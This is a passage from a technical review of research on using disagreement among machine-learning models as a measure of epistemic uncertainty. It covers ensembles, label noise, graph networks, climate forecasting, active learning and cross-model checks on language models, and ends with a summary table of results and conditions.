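The remedy meets both requirements almost perfectly, but partly by adding disagreement that more data cannot remove, because the number of fake examples grows with the number of real ones. With unlimited data and fully flexible networks, a network that favors class c would predict (pₖ + 0.05)/1.05 for k = c and pₖ/1.05 for every other class, where pₖ is the true probability. For an image that certainly shows a cat, the network that favors "cat" would give that class a probability of 100%, while the nine others would give it 95% and their own favorites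 the remaining 5%. The mutual information would never fall below about 0.10 nats, even though nothing is left to learn about the image. On MNIST, it averaged 0.245 nats over all training sizes, compared with 0.014 for ordinary ensembles.

Meeting the requirements also didn't make disagreement better at identifying errors. Fellaji and colleagues measured how often a misclassified image had higher mutual information than a correctly classified one. Conflictual ensembles scored 93.2%, 78.2% and 74.1% on the three datasets, compared with 93.4%, 82.6% and 74.8% for ordinary ensembles. Conflictual ensembles were better at recognizing unfamiliar images when trained on CIFAR-10 (74.2% against 69.1%), but slightly worse when trained on MNIST. Average disagreement can change in the right direction as data accumulate even if the ranking of individual cases doesn't improve.

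Later work has found the same decline with size elsewhere. Andreas Kirsch's *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2025) reported that epistemic uncertainty collapses in large models. As the title suggests, a large network may already behave like an average of many smaller ones, which would explain why separate copies differ little. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also found that disagreement shrinks as language models grow.

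### Noisy outcomes

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, asked why so many real datasets have large Rashomon sets. Their answer is noise in the labels. If each label flips at random with probability ρ, a model with error L on the clean labels has an error of

ρ + (1 − 2ρ)L

on the noisy ones. Take two models with errors of 5% and 10%, and flip 20% of the labels. Their errors become 23% and 26%, so the gap shrinks from five percentage points to three. With a tolerance of four points, the worse model now belongs to the Rashomon set, although it is just as bad as before at predicting the clean labels.

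Noise also makes errors harder to measure. On 1,000 cases, the standard error of the better model's error rate rises from 0.7 to 1.3 percentage points. Semenova and colleagues trace the consequences in four steps:

1. Noise increases the variance of the loss.
2. Models then do worse on new data than on their training data.
3. Analysts notice this during validation and choose a simpler model class, such as shallower trees.
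4. A larger fraction of the simpler class is close to the best model in it.

Semenova and colleagues confirmed the last step on 19 datasets. Rudin and colleagues offer this path as one theory of why the Rashomon effect is so common. A larger fraction of good models doesn't by itself imply more disagreement, though, since the simpler class may contain far fewer models. Semenova and colleagues therefore also compared the distinct sets of labels that good models produce. The average share of cases on which two such sets differ tended to increase with noise.

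Some increase in disagreement is legitimate, because a noisy label is less informative than a clean one. In the regression formula above, quadrupling the noise variance nearly quadruples the epistemic variance when n is large. The problem is disagreement that remains even after more data have made up for the noise.

Whether this happens depends on what the models predict. Suppose every case in a dataset has the same true probability p of a "yes", and the tolerance on log loss is 0.01. With plenty of data, good models can predict anything within about √(0.02p(1 − p)) of p, which is 7 percentage points when p is 0.5 and 4 points when p is 0.9. At a cut-off of 0.5, the good models give conflicting labels when p is 0.5 and identical labels when p is 0.9. The mutual information between two models at the ends of the range is about 0.01 nats for both values of p. Label disagreement therefore tracks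 noise near the cut-off, while mutual information between predicted probabilities mostly does not. A rigid model class can also prevent the problem, since Ali and colleagues found that random flips did not spread disagreement among straight lines.

*Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (Cavus, 2026) shows how easily labels near the 0.5 cut-off change. Cavus used software to train up to 20 models on each of nine credit datasets and kept those that ranked borrowers almost as well as the best model. He then recalibrated each model's probabilities with held-out data and counted how often the others' labels differed from the best model's. Recalibration reduced disagreement when the original probabilities were systematically wrong. If they were already well calibrated, it could increase disagreement, because the adjustments fitted noise in the held-out data and moved borrowers across the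 cut-off. Recalibration added information, so the extra disagreement can't mean that the lender knew less.

### Unfamiliar inputs

*Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) tested ensembles of graph neural networks, which process data made of linked nodes, such as molecules and roads, and update what they have computed for each node with information from its neighbors. On eight datasets, Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy found that the five networks in an ensemble barely disagreed. In classification, their disagreement, measured by mutual information, rarely exceeded a tenth of its maximum. An ensemble gave the correct answers less than 1% more probability than a single network did, compared with about 20% more in well-known image experiments.

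Low disagreement can be right when the data leave little uncertainty, but on a map of traffic speeds it was clearly wrong. The ensemble had a log loss of 2.39 (lower is better), while predicting the same average and spread everywhere scored 1.37. A Gaussian process whose uncertainty grew with distance from the sensors scored 0.98. The ensemble's speed estimates were better than the constant prediction, so its poor score came from overconfidence.

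The researchers also trained on nodes whose neighbors have few links to one another and tested on nodes with tightly connected neighbors. Performance fell sharply, and on one dataset the share of variation that the ensemble explained dropped from 60% to 36%. But the ensemble's advantage over a single network stayed below 3%. This is indirect evidence about disagreement, since the advantage depends partly on accuracy, but the advantage should have been larger if the members had disagreed much more on the unfamiliar nodes.

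Part of the explanation is that graph networks tend to make similar predictions for neighboring nodes. Suppose an unlabeled node lies between nodes labeled 0 and 1, every member fits both labels, and f is a member's prediction for the middle node. The squared differences along the two links add up to

f² + (1 − f)² = 0.5 + 2(f − 0.5)².

If this sum averages at most 0.6 across the members, the variance of their predictions can't exceed 0.05. Vieira and colleagues prove a general version, in which disagreement is small when predictions are smooth and every node is well connected to labeled ones. The limit comes from the network's design, so it applies whether or not neighboring nodes are alike. The limit can't be the whole explanation, because a Bayesian network of the same family did much better on the traffic data. The cause also differs from that in Young's collapse theorem, where every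 network learns to make the same hedged prediction because it is trained across many tasks.

Ensembles did much better in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (McAfee and Barnes, 2025), a study of El Niño, the recurring warming of the tropical Pacific that alternates with a cooler phase, La Niña. McAfee and Barnes used simulations of the climate from 1850 to 2100 so they could check predictions for a warmer future. Each network used three months of ocean temperatures, ocean heat and winds to predict which of four phases the Pacific would be in during each of the next 24 months. They trained three ensembles of 100 networks each, on data up to 1949, 2024 and 2098 respectively.

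On test data from 1850 to 1949, disagreement fell as the training period grew longer. From about 2040, disagreement rose along with the networks' errors. It rose most in the two ensembles that had not trained on the future climate. For predictions more than about ten months ahead, the aleatoric estimate fell slightly even as the predictions got worse, so a user who relied on it would have become more confident as the networks entered unfamiliar conditions.

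However, disagreement did not predict how large the errors would be. Its largest relative increase was for predictions a few months ahead, but errors grew more for those five to ten months ahead. Disagreement also rose by similar amounts whatever phase the Pacific started in, although performance deteriorated most when it started in La Niña. McAfee and Barnes explain that their measure, the variance of the predicted probabilities, shows how much averaging the networks helps, not how wrong they are.

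The difference between the two studies probably comes from the networks and the kind of shift. McAfee and Barnes used image networks, which do not average over neighbors in a graph, and the future climate changed how much their inputs varied. If warming had changed only how the Pacific responds to the same temperatures and winds, the inputs would have resembled the training data and disagreement would not have revealed the change. Results also depend on which networks are in the ensemble. The credal ensembles of Löhr and colleagues became much worse at detecting unfamiliar images when they included networks with a poorer fit.

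### Choosing which labels to buy

If disagreement reflects missing data, labels for the most disputed cases should improve a model faster than labels for random cases. Nguyen, Hoffman and McCormick (2025), in *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning*, tested this with a committee drawn from a Rashomon set:

1. Find every sparse decision tree within the tolerance, using TreeFARMS.
2. Group trees that give identical labels and keep one from each group.
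3. For each unlabeled case, compute the entropy of the committee's votes.
4. Buy the label of the case with the highest entropy, add it to the training data and repeat.

Removing duplicates changes the votes. Suppose eight of ten trees give identical labels on every case. The other two each give a different set of labels, but both disagree with the eight on a particular case. If each tree gets one vote, the vote on that case splits 0.8 to 0.2, with an entropy of 0.50 nats. If each distinct set of labels gets one vote, the split is 1/3 to 2/3 and the entropy is 0.64 nats.

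Nguyen and colleagues compared this method with a random forest committee, a version that kept duplicate trees, and random selection of cases. They used five datasets and repeated each experiment 15 to 100 times. Both Rashomon committees consistently did better than the random forest, by up to 20% on one dataset. The version with duplicates was sometimes slightly better than the one without. As more cases were labelled, the number of distinct sets of predictions fell toward a few, while the number of good trees usually kept growing. Counting good trees would therefore have made ambiguity seem to increase when it was decreasing.

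Nguyen and colleagues argue that restricting the committee to good models helps separate real uncertainty from noise. Their results offer only limited support for this. The largest gain was on MONK-1, an artificial dataset with a simple underlying rule, not on the noisier data about recidivism or restaurants. Vote entropy is also highest for cases whose labels are essentially random, so the method could keep requesting labels that don't improve its predictions. The committees also differed both in which labels they selected and in how well they predict. Comparing disputed cases with random ones, while using the same Rashomon committee for the final predictions, would isolate the value of disagreement.

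How informative the disagreement is also depends on the tolerance. On the restaurant data, Nguyen and colleagues recommend 0.016, the value at which test accuracy peaked. A smaller tolerance can leave a committee of near-copies, and a larger one adds poor trees whose disagreement carries little information. They suggest choosing a new tolerance after each label, though this would take much more computation.

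### Disagreement between language models

A language model can give the same wrong answer many times, so researchers have tried using a second model to catch confident errors. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) pools questions from several datasets and groups them by how much one model's answers vary. Even on questions where those answers varied little, the models disagreed more when the first model was wrong than when it was correct. Adding this disagreement to the uncertainty score helped a lot on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several articles. Some earlier systems would miss these errors because they consult other models only when the first model seems unsure.

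The paper calls variation in one model's answers aleatoric and disagreement between models epistemic. This uses the terms loosely, because one model's answers can also vary when it hasn't learned a fact that has only one correct value.

*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) uses a test that takes less computation. One model writes an answer, and a second model computes the probability it would have given to each token (a word or piece of a word). The score is the perplexity, which is one divided by the geometric mean of these probabilities. If the second model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the perplexity is 1.16. If the middle probability is 0.05 instead, the perplexity is 2.91. The second model doesn't have to write anything, and the score can be computed without knowing the correct answer.

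When the score was high, the researchers sent the question to the second model. This closed a substantial part of the performance gap between the two models without using the stronger one for every question. The result shows that disagreement is useful, but part of the signal comes from the second model being stronger. Disagreement between two equally weak models may reveal fewer errors. Perplexity can also be high just because a correct answer is worded unusually.

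The table lists the main tests and the conditions on which their results depend.

| Test | Result | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Average disagreement equals average error | Within about 3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 (Jiang and colleagues) | Labels occur as often as models vote for them; checking this requires labels |
| Disagreement bounds error on new data | Gives a valid upper limit | The critic's disagreement increases at least as much as the truth's |
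| Disagreement falls with more data | In 42% to 100% of steps for ordinary ensembles (Fellaji and colleagues) | Guaranteed on average for an exact posterior, if labels are independent given the true model |
| Disagreement does not fall with model size | Usually fails for ordinary ensembles | Conflictual training restores it, but adds disagreement that data cannot remove |
| Disagreement does not rise merely with noise | Often fails for labels | More likely to hold for mutual information between probabilities fitted with log loss |
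| Disagreement rises on unfamiliar inputs | Yes for El Niño forecasts; little sign of it in graph networks | The inputs themselves must change, and the network's design must let members differ |
| Disagreement identifies useful labels | Up to 20% better than a random forest committee (Nguyen and colleagues) | Depends on the tolerance; the comparison also changed the predictor |
| Disagreement warns of confident language model errors | Wrong answers came with more disagreement | The second model must not share the mistake |
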